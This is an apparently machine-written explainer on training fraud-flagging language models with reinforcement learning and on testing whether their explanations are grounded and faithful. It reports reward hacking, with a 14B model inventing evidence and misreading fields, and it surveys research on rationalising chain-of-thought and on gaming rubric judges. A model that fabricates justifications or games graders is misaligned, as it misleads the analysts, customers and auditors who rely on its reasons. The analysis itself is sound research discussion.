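# Rewarding explanations in fraud-flagging models, and testing whether the explanations are true to the decision

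## What it means for a model to explain a fraud flag

A fraud-flagging language model reads the record of an order or payment and returns a verdict of fraud or not fraud. It also returns an explanation, which is a short text giving reasons for the verdict. A verdict of fraud counts as a flag. Developers usually start with a general-purpose model and train it further on past orders whose outcome the bank already knows. Automated fraud scores have existed for a long time, but written explanations are newer, and they raise the problem of finding out whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to the verdict.

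The clearest published case is *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes training three open Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on orders from a Chinese global payment company. Each record lists the amount and the items, the card type and issuing bank, the shipping address, the location of the IP address and whether it belongs to a hosting server or a VPN, the number of days since the email address first appeared, and earlier orders that share an email, phone, card or IP address with this one. The model must list risk signals, then trust signals, then give an overall assessment, and end with one word, True for risky or False for not risky. In one printed output, the 14-billion-parameter model flagged an order and gave as its main reason that the same email address had been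 used for three cancelled 48-dollar orders, all on one card, while the new order used another. The model called this a likely case of card testing, in which thieves try stolen card numbers on small purchases.

An analyst reads the explanation while the order is still on hold, mostly to learn what to check. A customer whose order the shop refused may want the explanation to dispute the refusal, and in some places the law gives a right to reasons. An auditor reads hundreds of explanations months later to check whether the system relies on something it should not. Some of these readers are easier to satisfy than others. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a layperson may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms when a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. Presumably, a customer may likewise accept a flawed explanation that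 a fraud analyst would reject.

In an invented example, someone places an 84-dollar order that looks legitimate at first glance. The record shows an email address first seen 3 days ago, two failed payments that day, and an IP address belonging to a hosting company. The model gives fraud a probability of 0.91, and its explanation cites the email address and the failed payments. (One way to get such a number is to divide the model's probability for the word for fraud by the sum of its probabilities for that word and the word for not fraud.) Both cited facts are in the record, and most analysts would accept them as grounds for suspicion, but nobody can tell by reading the explanation whether either fact affected the 0.91.

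### Scores that get their explanation afterwards

Most fraud systems don't write explanations. Lin and colleagues name XGBoost and LightGBM, programs that combine many small decision trees over numerical features, as successful production tools. These programs output a number, and a second procedure, feature attribution, explains it by estimating how much each input field contributed. SHAP and LIME are the common methods. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes them as fitting a simple, readable model that imitates the opaque one on cases similar to the one being explained. For the 84-dollar order, the analyst would get a table showing how far each field pushed the score up or down.

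*CRAFT* (2026), a paper on language models for managing mobile networks, objects that these attribution methods fit a justification to a prediction that is already fixed, so the justification may not reflect how the model made the prediction. The objection is fair, but an attribution is calculated from the model's behaviour and estimates a definite quantity, though the estimate may be poor, on financial data as elsewhere.

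A language model's own explanation has no such calculation behind it. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that the model generates the explanation by the same process as the verdict, without access to information about how it reached that verdict. When the model writes that the failed payments led to the flag, that sentence is more of its output, not a measurement of the model as an attribution is. But the reader gets prose instead of a table, and the explanation can include reasons that the engineered features may miss, such as an odd mismatch between a customer's name and email address.

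### How the training works

Lin and colleagues judged it too expensive to have fraud experts write thousands of explanations for a model to copy, and worried that the experts would mostly pass on patterns they already knew. Reinforcement learning requires less expert writing because the model writes its own outputs. A scoring rule gives each output a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely.

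Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a popular way of doing this. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each case the model samples several outputs, and the scoring rule rewards each. The program then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the advantage of output *i*:

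$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of that output and $G$ is the number of outputs in the group (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage, lowers the probability of the rest, and limits how far a single update can move the model.

Suppose the model writes eight outputs for an order that the bank labelled as fraud, and six give the correct verdict. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight had been correct, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the group. GRPO uses the group's average as the expected reward, whereas PPO, an older algorithm, trains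 a second model of comparable size to predict it. Lin and colleagues used a close relative of GRPO called GSPO, which computes the advantage in the same way but makes its updates at the level of whole outputs. They chose it partly because GRPO tends to make outputs longer, and a payment system has to answer fast.

When the reward arrives only at the end of an output, every token (a word or a piece of one) in that output receives the same advantage. So if the reward depends only on the verdict, training reinforces both a correct verdict and whatever explanation happened to accompany it.

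### Plausible, grounded and faithful

People usually call an explanation "good" without distinguishing whether it is plausible, grounded or faithful. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader. It is grounded if it states only facts from the case file. It is faithful if it names the factors that actually influenced the model's decision.

The usual distinction between plausible and faithful explanations in language-processing research comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They objected that researchers kept conflating the two. They argued that human judges cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the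 explanation.Еvidence that users perform better with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better because the nicer-looking highlights would show them which answers to trust, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached those answers. Similarly, if a fraud team's analysts become more accurate after they start receiving explanations, that doesn't show the explanations are faithful.

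Groundedness is a separate check, though the terms are easy to confuse. Lin and colleagues use "factual faithfulness" to mean groundedness. A second language model compares each explanation with the order record and fails it for even one factual error. This comparison does not test what influenced the fraud model's verdict.

Philosophers drew a similar distinction for human action long before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. Its example is a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. There are good public-health reasons for the tax, and she could recite them accurately, but they are not why she introduces it. In 1963, Donald Davidson had pointed out that a person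 can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them, and he used this to argue that the reason someone acts on is a cause of the action. For a language model, one can leave motives aside and still ask whether a stated reason caused the decision.

An explanation can have any of the three properties without the other two. Suppose a model writes that the cardholder reported the card stolen last week, but the record contains no such report and the verdict was based on something else. The explanation is plausible but has neither of the other properties. "The order cost 84 dollars and the shipping address is valid" may be grounded, but no analyst would consider it a case for fraud, and the verdict may not have depended on either fact.

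An explanation can also be faithful without being true or convincing, and Lin and colleagues print a possible example. One record gave an email address a history of 1,960 days, more than five years. The 14-billion-parameter model's explanation listed this as a red flag because supposedly nobody had used the address for a transaction before, which is the opposite of what the field means. If that misreading did push the verdict towards fraud, the explanation correctly reported the cause of the verdict, even though it was false and would not convince anyone who checked the record. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which Othello would give Desdemona's unfaithfulness as his reason for killing her, though she was never unfaithful.

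An explanation that is plausible and grounded but not faithful is the main concern, because a reader can't detect the problem by reading the text or checking it against the record. Jacovi and Goldberg picture a judge who relies on a program's explanation of why a defendant is likely to reoffend, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives a hiring example from earlier work by Katie Matton and colleagues. Asked to choose a nurse, GPT-3.5 preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man in 74% of answers, and one explanation cited her problem-solving skills. With the genders swapped and everything else unchanged, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of answers, and one explanation cited her age and experience. Across 100 trials of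 each version, no explanation gave gender as a reason.

Luo and colleagues call such an explanation incomplete because it omits a factor that influenced the answer. They call an explanation unsound if it cites a factor that had no influence. The explanation for the 84-dollar order is sound if the email address and the failed payments both influenced the answer, and complete if nothing else in the record did.

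Perfect faithfulness is probably too much to ask of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and wanted a graded standard for judging when a method is faithful enough for a given use. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers have only indirect tests, which can disagree.

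### Verdict first or reasons first

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the input and on the tokens already written. If the verdict comes first, the reasons after it cannot have produced it, because they did not exist yet. If the reasons come first, they are part of what the model conditions on when it reaches the verdict. *CRAFT* writes this second arrangement as

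$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, t)$$

where $x$ is the case, $t$ the text of the reasons and $y$ the verdict. The formula leaves room for the reasons to shape the verdict. It does not require it, since $y$ also depends directly on $x$, and a model could pass over its own reasons and answer from the record.

A model told to give its reasons first may still start with its conclusion. Lin and colleagues gave this instruction to all three of their models, but after training, the 8-billion-parameter model tended to open its reasons with the conclusion ("appears to be low risk") and then justify it.

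Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the answer is often settled before the reasoning begins. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations just before the reasoning began. On most tasks, the classifier predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception was logical deduction, at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, where written reasoning also tended to improve accuracy most. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20% of cases in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task, so the answers mostly did not depend on the written reasoning. Misleading reasoning changed answers more often, on one task more than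 half the time for every model.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) altered a model's internal activations to reverse its choice about using a software tool. The model's written reasoning often rationalised the new choice instead of resisting it.

How closely a model's text matches its internal state depends partly on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how fast a large model's final answer became readable from its activations with how fast it became apparent to a second model that saw only the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on a general-knowledge test and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions, where the answer emerged at nearly the same rate in both. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the difference between the tests was smaller, with mismatches of 0.435 and 0.227.

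None of these experiments used fraud records. Giving a yes-or-no verdict on a short record seems closer to the tasks that Cox and colleagues used than to graduate-level science, so a model probably decides easy orders before it writes out its reasons. It may not do so when the order history is tangled. Lin and colleagues offer some evidence that writing out the reasons helps the model reach its verdict. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed fraud and false alarms) of 0.36 when it could reason freely and 0.18 when the prompt demanded brevity. But the brief version also gave the model a fixed list of signals to look for, so the length of the reasoning may not explain the gap.

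An explanation written after the verdict can still report correctly what moved the verdict, just as a person can say truthfully why they did something a minute ago. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compared explanations written before and after the answer in eight models that answer questions about images. The researchers removed one object from each picture, measured how far the answer probabilities shifted, and checked whether the explanation mentioned that object. The correlation between shift and mention was higher for explanations written after the answer (0.303 against 0.200 on one dataset and 0.264 against 0.129 on the other), and this held in all 16 comparisons. But all four correlations are low, and in either order the models often left out the object that had mattered. The results also may not carry over from images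 to payment records.

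## What happens to explanations when only the verdict is rewarded

The simplest way to reward a fraud model is to score its verdict but not the content of its explanation. Lin and colleagues trained their three Qwen3 models this way, and their results are the closest we have to a baseline for more elaborate rewards. An output received a verdict reward if its final word matched the bank's label, and a format reward if the reasons and the verdict were each inside the correct tags. The verdict reward counted 2.5 times as much as the format reward. A simple program could compute both, and neither depended on whether the reasons were good or even true.

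The format reward soon stopped affecting training, and the models learned from the verdict alone. They almost always got the tags right, and a bonus that every output receives disappears when the program subtracts the group's average. In the earlier example of eight outputs with six correct verdicts, the correct ones would now earn 3.5 and the wrong ones 1, but the advantages would still be +0.58 and −1.73.

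### The case for leaving the reasons unscored

Lin and colleagues trusted only one source of truth, the bank's label. Nobody had recorded which signals revealed each fraud, so they saw no way to verify the intermediate steps of an explanation. They also worried about reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If each plausible-looking step earns partial credit, a model can collect the credit without getting better at finding fraud. Rewarding the reasons experts already like would also make it harder to discover new signals.

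*SAFE-QAQ* (2026), which describes a fraud detector for audio and text, rejects a learned reward model as complex and expensive. It instead uses rules that give a correct answer five times as much weight as correct format. Some of its models are also rewarded for longer reasoning, without any check on its content.

This is a good argument against scoring whether a reason is a good one, but a much weaker argument against checking whether the record contains the stated fact. If the stated fact is that the email address is three days old, a program can look up the field. Lin and colleagues ran a similar automated check after training and, once they had seen the results, suggested that future work include one in the reward.

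### Better verdicts, mostly false alarms

The training set had 4,900 orders from June to December 2023, and 47% of them were fraudulent. This share was deliberately far above the natural rate, because a model trained on few frauds could earn most of the reward by calling every order legitimate. The test set had 5,000 orders from the following six months, of which 480 were fraudulent. A program that always answered "not risky" would be right on 90.4% of them, more often than any of the trained models, so F1 is a better measure here than accuracy.

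Multiplying the published error rates by the number of orders gives the following counts, before and after training:

| Model | F1 | Frauds caught, of 480 | Good orders wrongly flagged, of 4,520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.163 → 0.359 | 178 → 207 | 1,533 → 480 |
| 8 billion | 0.181 → 0.360 | 405 → 204 | 3,587 → 451 |
| 14 billion | 0.169 → 0.347 | 254 → 221 | 2,278 → 575 |

F1 roughly doubled for all three, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model flagged almost four in five good orders. After training, it flagged one in ten, but it also missed half of the frauds it used to catch. Much larger general models not trained on these orders, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had F1 scores between 0.12 and 0.18. The comparison included only language models, so we can't tell whether XGBoost would have done better on the same orders.

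The 14-billion-parameter model's score of 0.347 corresponds to about 796 flagged orders, of which 221 are fraudulent and 575 are not. About 72% of its flags therefore come with an explanation of why an honest customer's order looks fraudulent. A flagged order is still about three times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one (28% against 9.6%), which justifies a second look but is a poor reason to refuse the order. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common fraud is. With the same error rates, more than 96% of flags would be wrong at a shop where 1% of orders are fraudulent.

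The explanations barely reflect these odds. The card-testing explanation described earlier ends by calling the order a strong match for fraud. The reward did not encourage more caution, because a hedged explanation and a confident one receive the same reward if the verdict is the same. Training on a set that was nearly half fraud may also have made the models too likely to flag orders, though nobody has tested that.

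### What happened to the facts

An explanation for a wrong flag can still be grounded, because an honest customer may really have a new email address and two failed payments. Lin and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, to judge groundedness, and a single wrong amount or mismatched address failed the whole explanation.

The two smaller models passed more than 80% of the time both before and after training. The 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate fell by 46.7 percentage points. That rate can't have started above 100%, so after training the judge found an error in at least 46.7% of the model's explanations.

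Length doesn't explain the fall in the pass rate, even though a rule that fails a text for a single error is harder on long texts. The model's outputs shrank from an average of 523 tokens to 371 during training, while the 8-billion-parameter model kept passing with outputs of 447 tokens. The judge is a bigger worry, because Lin and colleagues don't say how many explanations it assessed and report no comparison with human judgements.

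The failed explanation they print, about the 1,960-day-old email address, shows that the test groups different kinds of error together. The explanation treated the address's five years of history as a red flag. It also listed as suspicious that the phone's registered owner was between 65 and 69, while the customer's name suggested somebody younger. The judge rejected the email claim because it contradicted the record, and the age remark because it was speculation. Neither is an invented fact in the ordinary sense, like a chargeback that never happened.

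The company's fraud experts regard a long email history as reassuring, and they said so in the prompt that required brevity. Under that prompt, a Qwen3-14B model correctly cited a 4,618-day-old email address as a reason for less suspicion. So a model of this size can interpret the field correctly, at least when the prompt explains what it means.

Putting the reasons first didn't keep the explanations grounded either. The 14-billion-parameter model followed the instructions, listing risk signals and trust signals before its verdict, yet it had by far the largest fall in groundedness. The 8-billion-parameter model's groundedness stayed above 80%, although it tended to open with the conclusion. This didn't reduce its reward, because the format reward depended only on the tags. The smallest model mixed signals and judgement in one loose paragraph. With the same prompt and the same reward, the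 three models produced three styles of explanation, which is roughly what one would expect when the reward doesn't depend on the explanation's wording.

None of this is evidence about faithfulness. The smallest model could cite five true facts and base its verdict on a sixth. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It found on other tasks that rewarding only the final answer can raise accuracy without making the answer depend on the written reasoning.

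### Did the largest model learn to persuade?

Lin and colleagues think the 14-billion-parameter model was fluent enough to fabricate convincing evidence for its verdicts and did so to maximise the reward, which they call reward hacking. They think the smaller models lacked the skill to do this.

The trouble is that there was nobody to persuade. A program compared one word with the bank's label, and a convincing fabrication earned exactly as much as a dull truth with the same verdict. The printed failure is also a strange piece of persuasion, because any fraud analyst would reject the claim about the email at a glance. (It is only one example, of course.)

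A version of the idea can survive this objection, because the verdict comes after the explanation and a false statement can therefore make the correct verdict more likely. If the record leaves the model undecided about a fraudulent order, an invented red flag might tip the output to "risky", and training would then reinforce the invention along with the verdict. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer receives the full reward. But false statements will spread this way only if they appear more often with correct verdicts than with wrong ones. If they are equally common in both, the positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Lin and colleagues did not report how often the false statements accompanied correct verdicts.

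They offer other explanations for why the smaller models held up so well. One is that heavy training on a narrow task may have made the larger model forget general abilities that had kept its text tied to the record. This fits the email example, where the model seems to have lost track of what a field means. It is less clear why the largest model should forget the most.

Another is unstable optimisation, with smaller models perhaps following a smoother path during training. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, offer a theory of how rewarding only the final answer could cause trouble of this kind. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$, and only right answers earn a reward, then most outputs teach it nothing when $p$ is small, and an occasional one causes a large jump. From their formulas, the variance of the update relative to its squared average is

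$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is 99 when the model is right 1% of the time and 1 when it is right half the time. This describes hard mathematics problems better than fraud verdicts. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model would have been right on about half of a balanced set, so this source of noise should have been mild.

Li and Ng also found that, across three benchmarks, models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, or on the long reasoning of such models, made more false statements or judgements than their ordinary counterparts. However, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports conflicting findings on whether reinforcement learning still has this effect when supervised training comes first. A general tendency also can't fully explain the fall here, because the two smaller fraud models had the same training and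 did not show it.

A model's false statements can also become more convincing even when training doesn't reward persuasion. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, rewarding only accuracy. Ten people judged 200 false descriptions from one of the models, half from before training and half from after. They spotted 70% of those from before training and 60% of those from after. Part of the reason may be that training removes obvious mistakes faster. The model's error rate fell from 47% to 19% on questions designed around errors that people easily notice, but only from 67% to 43% on questions designed around errors that people tend to miss. The remaining errors are therefore harder to notice on average. This could explain why a trained fraud model's false statements look persuasive, but not why there are more of them.

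On the published evidence, forgetting or some accident of training seems likelier to me than persuasion in the literal sense, but a few fairly inexpensive experiments would be better evidence than argument. To test for forgetting, one could ask the trained model to restate and interpret fields of the record without asking for a verdict. If it still misreads a 1,960-day history, the damage is general. To test for instability, one could repeat the training with different random seeds and smaller updates, and see whether groundedness collapses every time.

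To test whether the false statements earned reward, one could delete them from the explanations, have the model give its verdict again, and see whether accuracy drops. A related method is to swap explanations between the trained and untrained models. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) did this with models that rate image quality, and found that training had improved both the usefulness of the written reasoning and the model's scoring itself. If the trained fraud model's explanations made the untrained model more accurate, but helped less once the false statements were removed, some form of reward hacking would best account for this. A blind comparison like Pang and colleagues' could settle whether the falsehoods also persuade people.

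### Later fraud models

No replication of the 14-billion-parameter result appears to have been published, and later work has mostly stopped rewarding the verdict alone. *Traceable LLM Reasoning for Fake-Order Fraud Detection* (You, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepScrub, an 8-billion-parameter ByteDance model trained to detect orders placed to inflate a merchant's sales or an influencer's rank. Its training includes a reward for reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable. Removing that reward lowered the F1 averaged over the three classes from 0.853 to 0.844, so the reward improved the verdicts only slightly. The version without it was still trained with a small reward for resembling a reference explanation, so none of the comparisons tests a verdict reward alone.

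In a four-week live trial on about 10,000 orders, 91.8% of DeepScrub's fraud flags were correct, against 75.2% for the first-stage human reviewers. The 91.8% isn't comparable with the 28% above, because simple rules had already picked out these orders as suspicious and the two tasks differ. You et al. evaluate the verdicts and print two worked cases, but they give no score for groundedness or faithfulness, so we can't tell whether the extra reward made the explanations any truer.

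*SR-Fraud* (2026) takes another approach to payment fraud. Its agent uses confirmed outcomes to revise a store of knowledge through written reflection. It runs in weekly cycles and may use only outcomes at least two cycles old. This illustrates that the label an outcome reward depends on can arrive well after the decision.

In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) reviewed 49 sources, 18 of them on fraud and its investigation, and found that most of the fraud papers report offline task performance, better retrieval or accuracy on case studies. None of the 18 tested whether the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Gabani also rates the evidence on whether explanations are supported, and on whether tests can catch fabricated or unfaithful ones, as among the weakest in the collection.

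## Writing an explanation rubric and choosing who scores it

Rewarding the content of an explanation as well as the verdict requires scoring the explanation, usually with a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader applies one at a time. People make good graders but can't keep up with training. With eight explanations for each of Lin and colleagues' 4,900 training orders, there are 39,200 explanations to grade in a single pass through the data. So the grader has to be automatic, and the model will learn from the grader's mistakes as well as from the criteria.

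### Two explanations of one order

Suppose the model flags the 84-dollar order, which has a valid shipping address besides its three suspicious signals, and gives explanation A:

> The email address first appeared 3 days ago, and two payments failed today. People testing stolen cards often use new email addresses and fail a few times before a card works. The valid shipping address is weak evidence against fraud, but the order looks fraudulent.

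In another sample for the same order, it gives explanation B:

> This order is unquestionably fraudulent. The email address is only 3 days old, and five failed payments today point to someone testing stolen cards. An earlier chargeback confirms the pattern.

A simple rubric would have five criteria that earn points and one that costs points:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific field of the record | 1 | yes | yes |
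| Quotes at least one value, and every quoted value is correct | 3 | yes | no (two payments failed, not five) |
| Says why a cited fact bears on fraud | 2 | yes | yes |
| Mentions evidence against the verdict | 2 | yes | no |
| Gives reasons that fit the verdict | 2 | yes | yes |
| States something that is not in the record | −4 | no | yes (the chargeback) |
| Points | | 10 | 1 |

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe free software for this kind of grading. It divides the points by the largest possible total and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

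$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the answer for that criterion is yes and 0 if it is no. Explanation A scores 1 and explanation B scores 0.1.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that also gives points for every penalty avoided. The maximum is then 14 points. Explanation A still scores 1, but B rises to 0.36, and a blank explanation scores 0.29 because it contains nothing invented.

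Despite the difference in these numbers, both formulas give the same advantages in GRPO unless some explanation in the group falls below zero points, where Autorubric's lower limit applies, or the developer adds a verdict reward to the score. Both formulas start from the same points and then add or divide by constants. These constants are identical for every explanation of the same order, so they cancel when GRPO computes the advantages.

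### Choosing the criteria

The criteria are short and separate because graders are lenient with long ones. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, and collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as met but three stronger judges all marked it as unmet. In about a third of these cases, the criterion asked for two things and the answer supplied only one. A criterion like "quotes a field correctly and explains why it matters" could lead a grader to make the same mistake.

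Yes-or-no questions may also be easier to grade than scales. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy. On four graded qualities, such as helpfulness, it matched 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. The test had only one yes-or-no question, so, as they point out, the difference could come from the question's subject rather than its format.

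The wording of the question matters too. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), a study of refused applications, found that judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether its reasons were correct. A strong judge caught the useless ones when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work.

The criterion about contrary evidence is meant to protect honest customers whom a model flags by mistake. *SHERLOCK* (2025), which describes a system for reviewing risks in online shopping, builds training examples from both the risks an expert accepted and those the expert suspected but then ruled out. However, a language model infers the expert's reasoning from the final conclusion, so the examples teach a model to appear to weigh evidence more than they teach it how the expert actually reached the decision.

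Weights are a matter of judgement, but rubric writers can easily put too much weight on whether an explanation contains certain content. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a topic or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded verified correctness or avoiding unwanted content. In the fraud rubric above, the criterion for correct values and the penalty for invented content carry half of the total weight (7 of 14).

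Some criteria can come from the model's own errors. For *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) had a language model read failed attempts at coding, mathematics and chemical engineering problems and list what went wrong, which gave rubrics of about 250 items. These lists made a judge up to 11.6% more accurate at recognising reasoning that led to a wrong answer, mainly because it caught more errors. A fraud team that had read the 14-billion-parameter model's explanations would presumably add "treats a long email history as a risk" to its list of errors.

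A plain penalty is probably a safer start than an override, such as a rule that caps the score at 0.2 if anything in the explanation is invented. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that would reproduce the choices of a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score answers. On one of two data sets, the early rubrics relied on overrides, which a judge can easily misapply. Later rubrics dropped most of them and predicted the reward model's choices better on new examples.

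### Choosing a grader

| Grader | Cost | Reliability | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Almost nothing per explanation, but someone has to write the rules | Always gives the same answer, but can miss unusual wording | The text, the record and any list of known signals |
| Language-model judge | A small fee per explanation, much higher for a strong model | Varies widely between models and between criteria | The text, the record and the rubric |
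| Simulated reader | Thousands of human decisions first, then very little | Good for readers like those it learned from | The text and the record, with the true outcome used to compute the reward |

A program can settle whether an explanation names a field and quotes it correctly. It can also catch many inventions, especially if the model has to list its evidence before writing prose. Shin and Kim (2026), in *GLoC-EHR*, built a grader like this for a model that predicts hospital outcomes from patients' records. The program compares each finding the model lists with the events in the record, and requires a match on direction and negation as well as on the words. A supported finding earns $1-f$, where $f$ is the fraction of training records that contain it, so a routine blood test earns little. Repeated or unsupported findings earn nothing. With $m$ findings and a credit of $\xi_i$ for each,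 the reward is

$$r = 2\cdot\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\xi_i}{\max(m,4)} - 1$$

Training with this reward and a related loss reduced unsupported findings and left accuracy about the same.

Applying the formula to the 84-dollar order shows two problems. First, the bonus for rarity discourages the model from mentioning reassuring facts, which are common because most orders are honest. Suppose 5% of orders have such a new email address, 4% have two failed payments, 8% come from a hosting company, and 97% have a valid shipping address. Citing the email address and the failed payments gives a reward of −0.045. Adding the hosting company raises it to 0.415, but adding the shipping address instead raises it only to −0.03. Second, inventing a chargeback doesn't lower the reward while the list has four items or fewer, because the denominator stays at 4. A fraud version would need to penalize invented facts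 and have a separate criterion for contrary evidence.

If somebody has labelled the right reasons for each case, a program can check those too. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tests whether models identify risks in a patient's profile, such as a penicillin allergy that makes a related antibiotic dangerous. Its training cases are labelled with the correct risk categories, so rules can reward a model for naming the right ones without a learned grader. Lin and colleagues had no such labels, and most fraud teams probably don't either.

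A program that can't evaluate an argument can still check whether prose matches structured claims. *GRIDEX* (2026), on detecting synthetic speech, has the model fill in fixed fields and then write a description. One part of the reward checks the fields against reference labels, and another checks that the description agrees with the fields. A fraud model could likewise fill in "failed payments: 2" and lose points if it then wrote "five" in its description.

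None of this shows whether a true fact is a good reason for suspicion. *Defake-o3* (2026), which deals with AI-generated images, addresses that question by combining a match against reference evidence with a learned verifier. It includes the verifier because human annotations are incomplete, and a model may find valid evidence that the annotators missed.

### Language-model judges

A language-model judge can apply all six criteria, including the ones about relevance and contrary evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch's software scores each criterion in a separate call, so that a favorable judgment on one doesn't influence the rest. It also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion.

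The reliability of the scores depends mostly on which model assigns them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate models with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9%. Almost all of the Qwen model's errors were too lenient. It passed criteria that the panel rejected in 37.1% of judgements, and rejected criteria that the panel passed in 1.0%.

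How often graders disagree also depends on the criterion. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the same research reports, their grades differed on about 15% of the criteria requiring lists or depth, but on 27.9% of those requiring critical analysis. The criterion "Says why a cited fact bears on fraud" is presumably closer to critical analysis.

Rao and Callison-Burch also used a judge as the reward in a small training run, though the task was following instructions rather than classification. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four-fifths of a set of 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria, and Gemini 3 Flash scored the outputs. The judge cost about $12 for the run, or roughly a tenth of a cent per output.

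The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. On the 81 validation prompts, the best version of the model came midway through the third pass and scored 0.795, up from 0.756 before training. That gain is probably slightly overstated, because the same prompts were used to pick the best version. The largest improvements were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts, which would matter more in a fraud explanation, remained unmet.

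The decline after the third pass looks more like ordinary overtraining or instability than gaming, since a model that had learned to exploit the judge would usually have kept scoring higher. Either way, the last version of a model may not be the best one, so it is worth saving several and comparing them on fresh cases.

### Simulated readers

A rubric describes what a good explanation looks like, but a developer may care more about whether the explanation helps the reader decide correctly. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to reward that directly. Readers had to tell whether a short social-media post came from a person or from GPT-5.4. The explanations gave hints such as "look for em dashes" but no verdict, so that readers would examine the text instead of just accepting an answer.

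Over four months, Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw a post and a hint for each decision. With hints from ordinary language models, the volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then trained a simulator to predict these decisions. A frozen Qwen 3.6 model processes the post and the hint, and five small networks turn its internal activations into a probability that a person would answer "AI". On new posts, the simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly. The estimated ceiling was 72.9%, because people who see the same post and hint don't always give the same answer.

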